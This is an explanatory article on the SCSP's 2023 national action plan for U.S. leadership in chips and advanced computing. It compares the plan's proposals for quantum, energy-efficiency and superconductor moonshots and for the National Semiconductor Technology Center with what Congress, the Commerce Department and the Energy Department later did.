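# The Special Competitive Studies Project's National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics

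## Where the plan came from, and the factory subsidies it took as given

The *National Action Plan for United States Leadership in Advanced Compute & Microelectronics* is a set of proposals for American policy on computer chips. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit near Washington, published it in November 2023. Microelectronics covers chips and the devices, materials and packaging that make them up. Advanced compute is processing power, memory, storage and networks assembled at a scale beyond everyday computers. SCSP wanted the United States to lead in both through 2030 and beyond, and argued that small yearly improvements to the present kind of chip would not be enough.

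The reason is that the industry's basic method of improving chips, shrinking their transistors, is slowing down. Transistors are tiny switches whose states represent the ones and zeros of digital computing. A leading-edge chip, made with the newest and densest process in commercial use, holds tens of billions of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling regularly, and the rule that it doubles about every two years became known as Moore's law. Chipmakers kept to that pace for roughly 55 years by making transistors smaller. SCSP cites projections that this shrinking will reach its limits within about 15 years, and each step is becoming more expensive. Designing a chip of the 2-nanometre generation, then still in preparation, would cost an estimated $725 million, and a factory, or fab, to make such chips could cost more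 than $30 billion.

The US share of global chip fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Much of the new capacity went to Taiwan and South Korea, though American companies still play a leading part in designing chips and building the machines that make them.

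### The Commission and its successor

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Commission, and Ylli Bajraktari was its executive director. It delivered its final report, which included a chapter on chips, in March 2021. When it closed that October, its team carried on with Schmidt's backing, as Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. Bajraktari became SCSP's chief executive and later told senators, in the *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* for a forum on AI, that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the Commission.

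The founders modelled SCSP on a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched and Henry Kissinger led in the 1950s. According to the launch statement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (SCSP, 2021), the board included Robert Work, the Commission's former co-chair, and Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee. The defence act for fiscal 2021, in which Congress first authorised the chip subsidies, is named after Thornberry. So the Commission, SCSP and the lawmakers who dealt with chips were a fairly small circle, and it is often hard to say whose idea a given proposal was.

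The plan lists ten SCSP staff members and advisers, among them Brady Helwig, an associate director for economy, and PJ Maykish, a senior adviser. Maykish also spoke for it in the press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases a National Action Plan*. Their proposals fall under six headings, which SCSP calls lines of effort:

1. Launch: the government would start four moonshots, national programmes that each have one very hard technical goal, a deadline and a full-time manager.
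2. Organise: the National Semiconductor Technology Center (the Center), a new federally funded research body, would run ambitious projects in the style of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and invest in start-ups.
3. Research: Congress would spend more on basic research, keep the money flowing after 2027, and change the tax code so that chip companies do more of their own research in the United States.
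4. Scale: agencies and companies would develop the tools that new kinds of chip need, such as AI design software, simulated factories, new light sources for printing circuits, and better ways of stacking several chips in one package.
5. Assure: the United States and its allies would act together on the security risks of cheap hardware and of legacy chips, which SCSP defines as those made with older processes of 28 to 180 nanometres and which run cars, machinery and infrastructure.
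6. People: Congress would ease immigration for chip specialists, for instance by exempting relevant PhD holders from the cap on H-1B work visas, and agencies would help students design and build chips of their own.

The list omits the two largest chip policies of the day, factory subsidies and export controls. SCSP writes in the introduction that the document "does not directly address the need to build additional fabrication facilities", and it also sets aside export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. It discusses both only in Appendix A, among five further conditions of success. There SCSP writes that the subsidies already in law must bring some advanced fabrication back to the United States. It cites the Commission's call for several domestic sources of leading-edge chips, and the aim of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, of at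 least two clusters of leading-edge fabs. SCSP calls export controls "warranted" but no substitute for faster innovation.

The proposal for a fab subsidy came from the Commission, and the plan does not repeat it. SCSP does ask Congress to restore full expensing, a tax rule that lets a company deduct the whole price of a machine in the year it buys it, which would help anyone equipping a fab.

### What the Commission asked for

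In its final report, the Commission set the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Domestically, it asked the executive branch to write a national microelectronics strategy, and it asked Congress to create a 40% refundable tax credit for fabs and provide about $12 billion over five years for research. With a refundable credit, the Treasury pays the company any amount that exceeds its tax bill. This matters for fabs because they cost billions of dollars before they sell any chips.

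The case for the credit was that rival countries subsidized fabs more heavily. By the Commission's figures, American incentives cut the cost of a fab by 10 to 15%, while rival countries' incentives cut it by 25 to 30%. For a $30 billion fab, that means $3 to $4.5 billion in the United States and $7.5 to $9 billion in those countries. A company that built in the United States would give up $3 to $6 billion, before counting any difference in wages or construction time.

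A statute, a budget or an audit is enough to show that the government carried out a proposal. Showing that it did so because SCSP or the Commission asked requires a document that ties the decision to the adviser, such as a sponsor's statement crediting the adviser or a bill that copies its wording. Similarity between a proposal and a policy proves little, because trade associations, think tanks and members of Congress were all asking for similar things at the same time. Dates are more useful, since they can rule influence out.

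SCSP cannot have influenced the defence act for fiscal 2021, which authorised the fab subsidies, because the act became law in January 2021, nine months before SCSP existed. Section 9902 authorised the Commerce Department to subsidise fabs, and section 9906 authorised the research programmes, including the Center. The tax credit had also been proposed before 2021, in the first substantive section of a 2020 House bill, the *CHIPS for America Act*. The Commission may well have influenced the defence act, although its final report came two months after the act became law. It had already been sending Congress recommendations, and Bajraktari says that lawmakers enacted many of them, though without naming the chip provisions. SCSP's plan came out in 2023, more than a year after Congress had funded the subsidies.

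### What Congress and the White House did

That money came in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 (the CHIPS Act). Congress appropriated $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research, and created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip fabs and in plants that make chipmaking equipment. The research sum was close to the $12 billion the Commission had wanted, but the Commerce Department has since cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of it.

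The strategy, which Congress had required in the defence act, took longer. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, published the *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* in March 2024, three years after the Commission's report. It is a strategy for research, which is narrower than what the Commission had in mind. SCSP had welcomed the effort in its plan as "a positive step" before the final text was out. The strategy seems to have had little influence so far. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Semiconductors* (2026) that the Center's new charter does not mention it.

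The tax credit came closest to the Commission's request, which was a rate of 40%. Congress set the rate at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For a fab that costs $30 billion, on the generous assumption that all the spending qualifies, the Commission's rate would have returned $12 billion to the company. The 2022 credit would have returned $7.5 billion, and the current one would return $10.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion less than the Commission's figure.

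Companies can also collect grants on top of the credit, so the total subsidy may exceed what the Commission had in mind. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion for its Texas fabs is 12.8% of the expected investment. If all of that investment qualifies for the credit, the total subsidy is nearly 38% at the original 25% rate and almost 48% at 35%. GAO found that Commerce officials considered the expected credit when they set the size of grants. But they had settled awards for the first 40 projects by the end of January 2025, when the rate was still 25%, so the later increase came on top of the subsidy they had planned for. The increase also applies to fabs that companies had started long before, provided the property enters service after 2025, so some of the additional money rewards decisions that companies had already made.

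To qualify for the credit, a project must begin construction by the end of 2026, a deadline Congress left unchanged when it raised the rate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had recommended in a 2024 policy brief that Congress extend the credit to the end of the decade and open it to companies that design chips but own no fab. Read reports in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill* that the trade association SEMI took company tax executives to Congress to press for an extension. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, instead urges Congress to let the credit lapse, calling it a hidden subsidy for data centres in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*. The credit was still due to lapse on schedule when Michel wrote on 12 November 2026.

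### The subsidised fabs in 2026

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding, 89% of the amount available, to 24 companies for 49 projects. It had also lent $6.8 billion to three companies. Leading-edge production was the priority. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59% of the funding awarded by January 2025 was for leading-edge logic chips (the processors that do the calculating), about 20% for leading-edge memory, and 10% for current-generation and older chips.

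President Trump urged Congress in March 2025 to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress did not, and the administration renegotiated grants instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thought a grant should be 4% or less of a project's value. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and Micron, an American memory maker, met that limit by promising to invest more. Micron also received another $275 million. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no chip factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or cut.

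The Commerce Department awarded Intel $7.865 billion for six projects, payable as the company reached agreed milestones. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, made up of the $5.7 billion still unpaid on that award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. Commerce dropped the outstanding milestones and the requirement to report progress on them. It agreed to treat the six projects as complete once Intel had spent an amount equal to the award. Intel had already spent that much, so the projects counted as complete on the day of the deal.

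The government's stake in Intel has been a very good investment. GAO estimates that it was worth $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, and the paper gain of nearly $36 billion is larger than all the direct funding awarded under the programme. The deal is harder to defend as a way of getting fabs built, because the government gave up the conditions that tied its money to construction. It kept a right to buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company ceases to own at least 51% of its manufacturing business. Intel's finance chief described the arrangement as a deterrent to selling that business. Some analysts expect the deal to create a national champion, while others expect it to lead to favouritism and inefficiency.

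The deal also inflates the overall figure for progress. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42% of the direct funding awarded up to then. But $7.9 billion of that went to Intel, mostly because of the new terms. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22%. They had finished 24 milestones. All those with a contractual due date were finished by it, and about half of the 24 were finished by the earlier date the parties had expected. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind the expected date.

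Several of the largest projects are running years late by the companies' own first announcements. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Project | First target for opening or production | Later target | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies; environmental review |
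| TSMC, first fab in Phoenix, Arizona | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install the equipment |
| TSMC, second fab in Phoenix | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; then faster demand from AI |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site and a larger project |

Slow federal funding was one cause of the delays. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, but Commerce did not announce its first final award until September 2024, and Samsung and TSMC both pushed back production dates while they waited. Companies that want faster payment have an obvious motive to blame the government, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But there is some independent evidence that they were counting on the subsidy. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring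 in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act. Customer demand matters at least as much as subsidies. TSMC moved up the opening of its second Phoenix fab by a year, which an executive attributed to demand for AI.

The newest awards have shifted away from fabs. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, Commerce added nine projects, and only two of them make or package chips: a Bosch plant in California for power semiconductors ($225 million) and a small Powerex packaging facility in Pennsylvania ($3 million). The other seven, for mining, metals and magnets, received $537 million of the $765 million in new direct funding. The companies behind all seven gave the government equity in return.

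## The four computing goals and the case for them

The fabs that Congress subsidised will mostly make better versions of the present kind of chip. SCSP wanted the government to pay for new kinds of computer as well, and its argument has four steps:

1. AI, science and defence will keep needing more computing power, at about the pace that Moore's law used to deliver.
2. Smaller transistors will not deliver it for much longer, and they no longer bring energy savings to match.
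3. New kinds of computer take 10 to 20 years to reach the market, and chip companies put most of their research money into the next few generations of ordinary chips.
4. The government should therefore pay for the early, risky work, through moonshots.

### The argument and the evidence since

The first step looks sound. AI workloads had become dominant by 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Grand Challenge RD Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025). But a company can also get more computing power without better chips, by buying more of the existing ones and running them side by side, provided it can pay for them and find the electricity. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites a projection that the world's data centres will draw more than 160 gigawatts by 2030, and warns of pressure on the grid and rising costs for AI companies. If chips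 improve too slowly, companies may first notice the effect in higher electricity costs.

The energy problem goes back two decades. Until the mid-2000s, a smaller transistor also used less power, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. After that, chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip, so they began putting several processors on each one. As a result, supercomputers' efficiency gains slowed. By industry figures that SCSP cites, going from a trillion calculations a second to a thousand trillion took 2.8 times as much power, and the next thousandfold step took 9 times as much. The work done per unit of energy therefore rose about 360-fold in the first step and only about 110-fold in the second.

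Industry roadmaps project at least another decade of smaller transistors, using materials one atom thick and designs that stack transistors, according to an endnote in the plan. Schmidt and Bajraktari are more pessimistic in the opening letter, where they write that Moore's law "is breaking down". The increase in the effort required is clearer. An economic study that SCSP cites found that the industry needs 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace as it did in the 1970s.

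SCSP sees three ways forward: stacking and specialising ordinary chips, building switches from new materials, and computing in a fundamentally different way. It describes a computer as a stack of layers, with materials at the bottom, followed by devices (the switches), circuits, processor layout, system architecture, algorithms, software and applications. Smaller transistors improved one layer, and programmers could mostly leave the upper layers unchanged. A new kind of switch may need new circuits, design tools and programs, so SCSP wants specialists in all the layers to work together, which is called co-design. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor RD Programs Essential Innovation for U.S. Technology Leadership* (2025) makes a similar case and reprints SCSP's diagram of the stack. The association's members stand to receive research money, so its agreement is weak evidence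 that the argument is right.

SCSP's most dramatic claim is that, on current trends, computing could need more energy than the world generates by 2040. It puts computing's share of the world's electricity at about 5% in 2023, so demand would have to grow by 19% a year for 17 years to reach 100%, assuming generation stayed flat. If data centres drew the newer projection's 160 gigawatts around the clock, they would use about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, just under 5% of the roughly 30,000 the world now generates. Their use would then have to grow by about 36% a year throughout the 2030s to match current world generation. Operators would run short of affordable electricity long before that, so the claim is a poor forecast, though it works as an argument for more efficient chips.

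The 10-to-20-year delay is harder to reconcile with the goals' deadlines. SCSP gave the quantum moonshot five years and the superconductor production line seven, probably because researchers had already been working on both technologies for decades. If so, the gap in private funding also varies by technology. SCSP acknowledges "significant private investment" in quantum computing and mainly fears that investors will lose patience. The case for public money is stronger for technologies with few commercial backers, such as reversible computing.

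Too little private research is a reason for public research spending in general, but not for moonshots in particular. For those, SCSP argues that a hard goal focuses everyone's efforts and that a full-time manager is answerable for reaching it, as in the Apollo programme. But a new kind of computer, unlike Apollo, also has to outperform an existing technology that keeps improving, since ordinary chips get better every year. SCSP cites the White House's 2015 challenge to build a computer as energy-efficient as the human brain as an example of a moonshot, but does not discuss how it turned out.

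### Hybrid computing

The first moonshot would join several kinds of computer into one system. Ordinary chips would act as the user interface, and software would send each part of a problem to the hardware best suited to it. In a chemistry problem, for example, a conventional supercomputer might run most of the calculation and use a quantum processor to simulate the behaviour of a few electrons. SCSP also wanted to include neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's networks of neurons and use very little power.

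A manager at the Energy Department, the Center or another agency would build the system around a national security task, such as combining open-source intelligence or advising military commanders. SCSP gave this goal no deadline or performance measure, so of the four goals it least fits SCSP's own definition of a moonshot.

Deelman (2025) complained in *Science* that the United States had no long-term plan for the next era of high-performance computing. The Energy Department has since taken up much of the hybrid idea, though for scientific research. In a June 2026 press release, *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026), it promised a national facility that would offer several types of quantum computer and connect them to its supercomputers and AI systems. IBM has offered the wider programme, the Genesis Mission, up to $50 million worth of time on its quantum machines. The announcement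 does not mention neuromorphic chips.

### A million qubits by 2028

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, but it can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A machine with many linked qubits should be able to solve some problems, such as simulating molecules, in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. A physical qubit is a single device, such as a trapped atom or a small superconducting circuit, and slight disturbances can cause it to make errors. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that together hold one qubit's worth of information, so the machine can detect and correct errors in individual physical qubits. A fault-tolerant computer corrects errors fast enough to complete long calculations.

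SCSP called for a fault-tolerant machine with one million qubits by 2028, but did not say whether it meant physical or logical qubits. A common rule of thumb is 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one, although some newer designs are intended to need 100 or fewer. At 1,000 to one, a million physical qubits make 1,000 logical qubits, while a million logical qubits would need a billion physical ones. SCSP probably meant physical qubits, since it lists combining them into logical ones among the problems still to solve.

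The government has since set the same target year for a smaller machine. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14413, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). It begins a national effort to build a quantum computer for scientific discovery and deliver at least one to an Energy Department site. The order gives no date for the machine, but the next day the Department of Energy launched an initiative called Quantum Genesis with a target of 2028. The department asked companies about a machine with 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026). That would take 150,000 to 250,000 physical qubits at 1,000 per logical qubit, which is at most a quarter of SCSP's million, or about 2% of the million at 100 per logical qubit.

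In September the Department of Energy opened a competition worth up to $215 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). Entrants have to aim for at least 100 logical qubits by 2028, according to *DOE $215M Q Competition* (Ivezic, 2026). Even that target is ambitious, since in 2025 IBM was planning a machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029.

DARPA is working to a later date than SCSP. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative tests whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In October 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq to the final stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). At this stage, according to IBM (2026), independent experts test the hardware and engineering plans to judge whether the company can build a fault-tolerant machine. SCSP's goal of a million qubits by 2028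 looks very unlikely to be met, since that question is still open two years before the deadline.

It may also be hard to tell whether the smaller machine succeeds. The Energy Department has chosen eight scientific problems for judging the first systems but, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, has published no benchmarks for them. A company could then meet the qubit target without anyone agreeing that its machine is useful. In the June order, Trump gave the department 180 days, until 19 December, to set up a national centre for measuring the performance of quantum computers.

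SCSP also wanted a full-time manager who would report directly to the Vice President, a renewed National Quantum Initiative (the federal research programme that Congress set up in 2018) and an update to the 2018 national strategy. Trump gave the job of coordination to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who has many other duties. The updated strategy is due by 19 December. Congress let the law behind the initiative expire in 2023 and had not renewed it by June 2026, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). So the executive branch has done some of what SCSP asked, but nothing in the order credits SCSP.

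Federal money for quantum computing is coming from several sources. The administration planned to give nine quantum companies $2 billion in grants in return for equity, much as it had done with Intel. *Trump signs orders calling for a powerful quantum computer by 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites press reports that about $1 billion of this would go to IBM and $375 million to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. In October the Pentagon added a package of about $350 million, including a conditional loan of $150 million to the start-up PsiQuantum, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). But *DOE Launches 'Quantum Genesis' Initiative* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the Energy Department did not explain how it would pay for Quantum Genesis when it launched the program. Some Democrats in Congress worried that the wider Genesis Mission was taking money from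 existing research.

### A thousandfold, then a millionfold, cut in energy use

SCSP's third and most ambitious goal was to cut the energy that computing uses by a factor of 1,000 within ten years and 1,000,000 by 2040. It cites a 2020 plan by the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium, for these figures. SCSP writes "energy consumption", but the heading shows that it means energy per computation. Total consumption could still rise if more efficient computing led people to do much more of it.

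A thousandfold gain in ten years requires efficiency to double every year, since ten doublings make 1,024. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, would give only a 32-fold gain in the same period. The table starts from 2023.

| Pace of improvement | Gain by 2033 | Gain by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every two years | 32-fold | About 360-fold |
| Efficiency doubles every year | 1,024-fold | About 131,000-fold |
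| SCSP's targets | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

After a 1,000-fold gain by 2033, engineers would need another 1,000-fold gain in seven years to meet the 2040 target, so performance would have to double about every eight and a half months. Doubling every year would miss the target by a factor of nearly eight.

SCSP's long-term hope was reversible computing. Ordinary logic discards information. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Current chips use thousands to tens of thousands of times more energy per logic operation. A millionfold cut would therefore go below the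 limit, which is impossible for a chip that still erases bits.

A reversible computer gets around the limit by not erasing information. Its gates keep enough information to recover their inputs from their outputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory. The circuits also change their voltages gradually, so that most of the energy flows back to the power supply for reuse. Reversible computers need extra circuitry and memory, and they switch more slowly.

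SCSP calls the Landauer limit "the ultimate limit to scaling energy efficiency", which is true only of computers that erase information. A more serious problem is that SCSP's favoured technology, reversible computing, would miss the ten-year target of a 1,000-fold improvement even if it met SCSP's benchmark, and would still be a prototype. The benchmark, given in an endnote, is for engineers to build reversible processors within ten years that do 20 times as much work per unit of power as their conventional competitors. Those competitors will have improved too. If ordinary chips became 32 times as efficient by 2033, the reversible processor would be 640 times as efficient as a 2023 chip. If their efficiency doubled only every three years, the figure would be about 200.

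SCSP wanted the Energy Department's Advanced Manufacturing Office and Office of Science to run this moonshot together, with help from the Center and the national laboratories. It also asked Congress to fund the department's Microelectronics Science Research Centers, which the CHIPS Act had authorised. In December 2024 the department announced $179 million for three of them. Their basic research on materials, devices and manufacturing could contribute to the goal, but they are much less than a national programme with a deadline. The department's *Recentering Microelectronics in America* proposes using AI for co-design across the whole stack, partly to find "ultra-efficient" components. Nothing on the scale of Quantum Genesis seems to exist for energy efficiency, although the potential savings would reach every data centre.

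### Superconductor electronics

Some materials, called superconductors, carry current with no resistance when cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Engineers can make a very fast switch, called a Josephson junction, by placing a thin barrier between two superconductors. When the current exceeds a threshold, the junction gives off a tiny voltage pulse, and a circuit can treat a pulse as a 1 and its absence as a 0. Producing a pulse takes far less energy than switching a transistor.

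The drawback of superconducting chips is the energy needed to cool them. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and real ones need several times more. A superconducting chip therefore has to use hundreds of times less energy than an ordinary chip to match its total energy use once cooling is included. The DISCoVER Expedition, a research project at the University of Southern California, includes cooling when it compares two low-energy families of superconducting logic with ordinary chips. One of them, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, switches gradually, which also makes it suitable for reversible computing.

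Low density is another weakness. SCSP cites a 2023 proposal to reach 400 million devices per square centimetre. At that density, a chip the size of a quarter would hold about 1.8 billion devices, while a leading-edge chip of that size has tens of billions of transistors.

SCSP wanted the United States to lead in scaling up the technology by 2030. A manager at the Center, the Energy Department or another agency would ensure that a commercial production line opened in the country, using 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size in modern fabs. The manager would also fund work on a supercomputer that combines superconducting circuits with light-based and ordinary ones, and develop a strategy to train 1,000 engineers by 2030.

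The closest thing to this in 2026 is the funding for quantum computing. IBM, Rigetti and D-Wave, all reported recipients of the new grants, make their qubits from Josephson junctions, so some of their skills and equipment may carry over to superconducting logic. Trump also told the National Science Foundation to start a network of quantum training institutes. But the June order has no provision for superconducting logic, and making quantum processors is a much smaller job than mass-producing chips with hundreds of millions of junctions. Judging by how long the subsidised fabs have taken, a company would have to start building almost immediately to open a line by 2030.

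### What the plan left out: data centres and power

SCSP makes no recommendation on building AI data centres or supplying them with electricity, both of which have since become central to computing policy. Data centres already figure in the dispute over the chip tax credit, and House appropriators declined to fund more AI supercomputers at the Energy Department until they understood the infrastructure and running costs, as Zhang reported.

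SCSP could reply that it was planning for the period after 2030, when smaller transistors might no longer be enough. Power stations and transmission lines are also a different subject, and SCSP was preparing a series of plans on different technologies. This reply has some merit, since a plan about the transistor's successors does not need to cover planning permission at length.

Schmidt and Bajraktari describe the years "between now and 2030" as "the critical window" for the competition with China, but on the plan's own timetable, reversible processors would still be at the prototype stage in 2033. Until 2030, the United States could add computing power mainly by making or buying more ordinary chips and finding the electricity to run them. SCSP warned that AI was rapidly increasing the demand for energy, but its only remedy was more efficient hardware, most of which would arrive too late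 to help.

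## The national research center, its investment fund and the money for research

SCSP wanted the Center to help run several of its moonshots. By late 2023, the Commerce Department planned to use the Center mainly to train workers and give researchers design tools and access to prototyping lines. A start-up with a new kind of switch needs a prototyping line to show that a factory could make the switch, and can rarely afford one. SCSP agreed that this lack of access was the main obstacle to new chip technology, but thought the Center should also run ambitious research programmes of its own.

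### The design of the Center and its fund

SCSP's design for the Center combines the models of DARPA and imec. DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time and gives them a budget to pay outside teams to pursue a hard technical goal. Imec, a research centre in Belgium, has its own chipmaking equipment, which rival companies share for research that is still years away from a product. The Center would have a strong central hub, possibly split between several sites, with prototyping facilities and specialist centres around it. Its own technical staff would support the programme managers, and companies and universities would lend it people for short periods. It could also fund promising work at other agencies.

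SCSP credits part of DARPA's success to its freedom from external pressures, and wanted the Center to have similar freedom in setting its research agenda. It did not explain how to protect that freedom in an organisation that spends billions of dollars of public money. DARPA is part of the Pentagon, so an agency can evidently have this freedom without being legally separate from the government. But the Commerce Department had already chosen to make the Center separate, which later gave the Trump administration its legal grounds for removing the Center's operator.

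The investment fund would back seed and early-stage start-ups, where SCSP saw the largest gap in private money. Chip companies need a lot of capital before they have a product, and an ordinary venture fund lasts only about ten years, which is too short for most new chip technologies. SCSP proposed a 20-year fund with an initial $500 million. Experienced private-sector managers, possibly at an outside organisation, would choose the investments, and a council of investors and technologists would advise them. An incubator alongside the fund would offer founders equipment, mentors and a help desk to guide them through dozens of federal programmes.

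The fund would also be "evergreen", reinvesting its profits in more companies or in the Center's other work. That would be hard for a fund that expects most of its investments to fail. If nine in ten equal investments return nothing, the tenth has to return ten times its cost for the fund to break even.

### Natcast and its critics

The Commerce Department announced in April 2023 that a new non-profit would run the Center. The trustees incorporated it that October, a month before SCSP published the plan, and later renamed it Natcast. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, Commerce announced a ten-year agreement with Natcast worth up to $6.3 billion. Natcast was to receive another $1.1 billion for advanced packaging. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency in charge of the chip research programmes, published the announcement as *Department of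 Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*.

Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members. It planned a site in New York for the most advanced chip-printing machines, one in Arizona for prototyping and packaging, and one in California for chip design.

Brady Helwig, who had written the plan with Maykish, was disappointed with the result. In early 2025 he and Arrian Ebrahimi, formerly of TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association, criticized the Center as slow, cautious and too dependent on consensus among companies in rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. They feared that if the Center came to rely on membership fees, it would end up doing contract research for the big chipmakers. They wrote that imec avoided this because the Flemish government supplied more than half of its money for the first decade. Imec also let its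 members share early research openly and kept tighter control over results close to market.

Helwig and Ebrahimi wanted Congress to fund the Center for five more years and wanted Natcast to hire managers on the DARPA model. Natcast's investment fund was to have $500 million, the amount SCSP had proposed. They wanted the fund to lead investment rounds because chip companies' venture arms, which usually lead them, prefer start-ups that suit the companies' existing research. They also wanted the fund to place some of its money with other venture funds to attract more private capital.

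Their criticism is a little harsh on Natcast, which had existed for less than two years and had only just received its long-term agreement. Commerce had taken more than a year after the CHIPS Act to get the non-profit started. In *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Zhang (2025) reports that the department caused further delays in 2025. One person close to the work told Zhang that the department's new leaders withheld approvals, and that this delayed the research agenda, the fund and all three sites. Helwig and Ebrahimi had urged the government to reform the Center because starting over would waste time, but Commerce started over anyway.

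### The legal case against Natcast

On 25 August 2025 Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the agreement had been void from the start and that the department would no longer rely on Natcast to run the Center. NIST took over the job. The legal argument rests on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, under which an agency may create a corporation to do government work only if a law specifically allows it. The Justice Department set out its reasoning a week later, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025):

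1. Congress told Commerce to establish a center and run it as a public-private consortium, but did not mention a corporation. Elsewhere in the CHIPS Act it expressly told the Energy Secretary to create a non-profit foundation.
2. Commerce created Natcast in all but name. It picked the committee that picked the trustees, and gave them a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws that they largely adopted.
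3. Natcast acted as an agency, since it was to carry out a task that Congress had given to Commerce, with public money.

The first point is strong, and the facts behind the second are hard to dispute. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the Commerce Secretary and had helped choose the selection committee. But the Office of Legal Counsel had earlier told Commerce informally that the arrangement was lawful, while warning that the question was close. The office now blamed that advice on loose wording in an older opinion. Its opinions guide the executive branch but are not court rulings.

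Lutnick went further in a Commerce Department press release, calling Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists. There is little evidence for this. Natcast replied, according to Work Shift, that its trustees were unpaid and that Commerce approved its budget and reviewed its work every week. Natcast had also drawn only about $50 million of the $7.4 billion when the Justice Department wrote its opinion.

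The legal problem does not explain everything that Commerce cancelled. The department could have taken control of the three sites itself, but it dropped them. In December 2025 it ended a $285 million award for an institute to develop digital twins, which are simulated versions of factories and machines that engineers can experiment on. SCSP had wanted the Center to build such simulations. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, which ran the institute, had existed for decades, so the argument against Natcast did not apply to it. Officials told GAO that the award did not fit the administration's priorities.

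### A venture investor inside the government

In September 2025 NIST opened a single call for research proposals. Applicants must ask for at least $10 million and may have to give the government shares, patent licences or a portion of their revenue. Zhang reported that NIST staff described this as close to a venture-capital approach. Two former Commerce officials expected the money to speed up companies' product development rather than fund riskier, exploratory research.

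House Science Committee Democrats (2025) objected that established chip companies would not give up equity for research money, and that using the whole programme this way would violate the CHIPS Act. The equity objection now looks too strong, since the reported recipients of the planned quantum grants include IBM and GlobalFoundries. The legal objection is more serious, because Congress divided the research money among several programmes and required a consortium to run the Center.

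NIST re-established the Center in April 2026 through its *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026). NIST's CHIPS Research and Development Office administers the Center, whose members include federal agencies, companies that win awards and anyone else the office invites. The charter commits no money, and the official in charge can change it at any time. DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026) points out that the charter has no technical goals, milestones or governing bodies. It also leaves out SCSP's main proposals for the Center: a central hub, an independent technical staff and DARPA-style managers.

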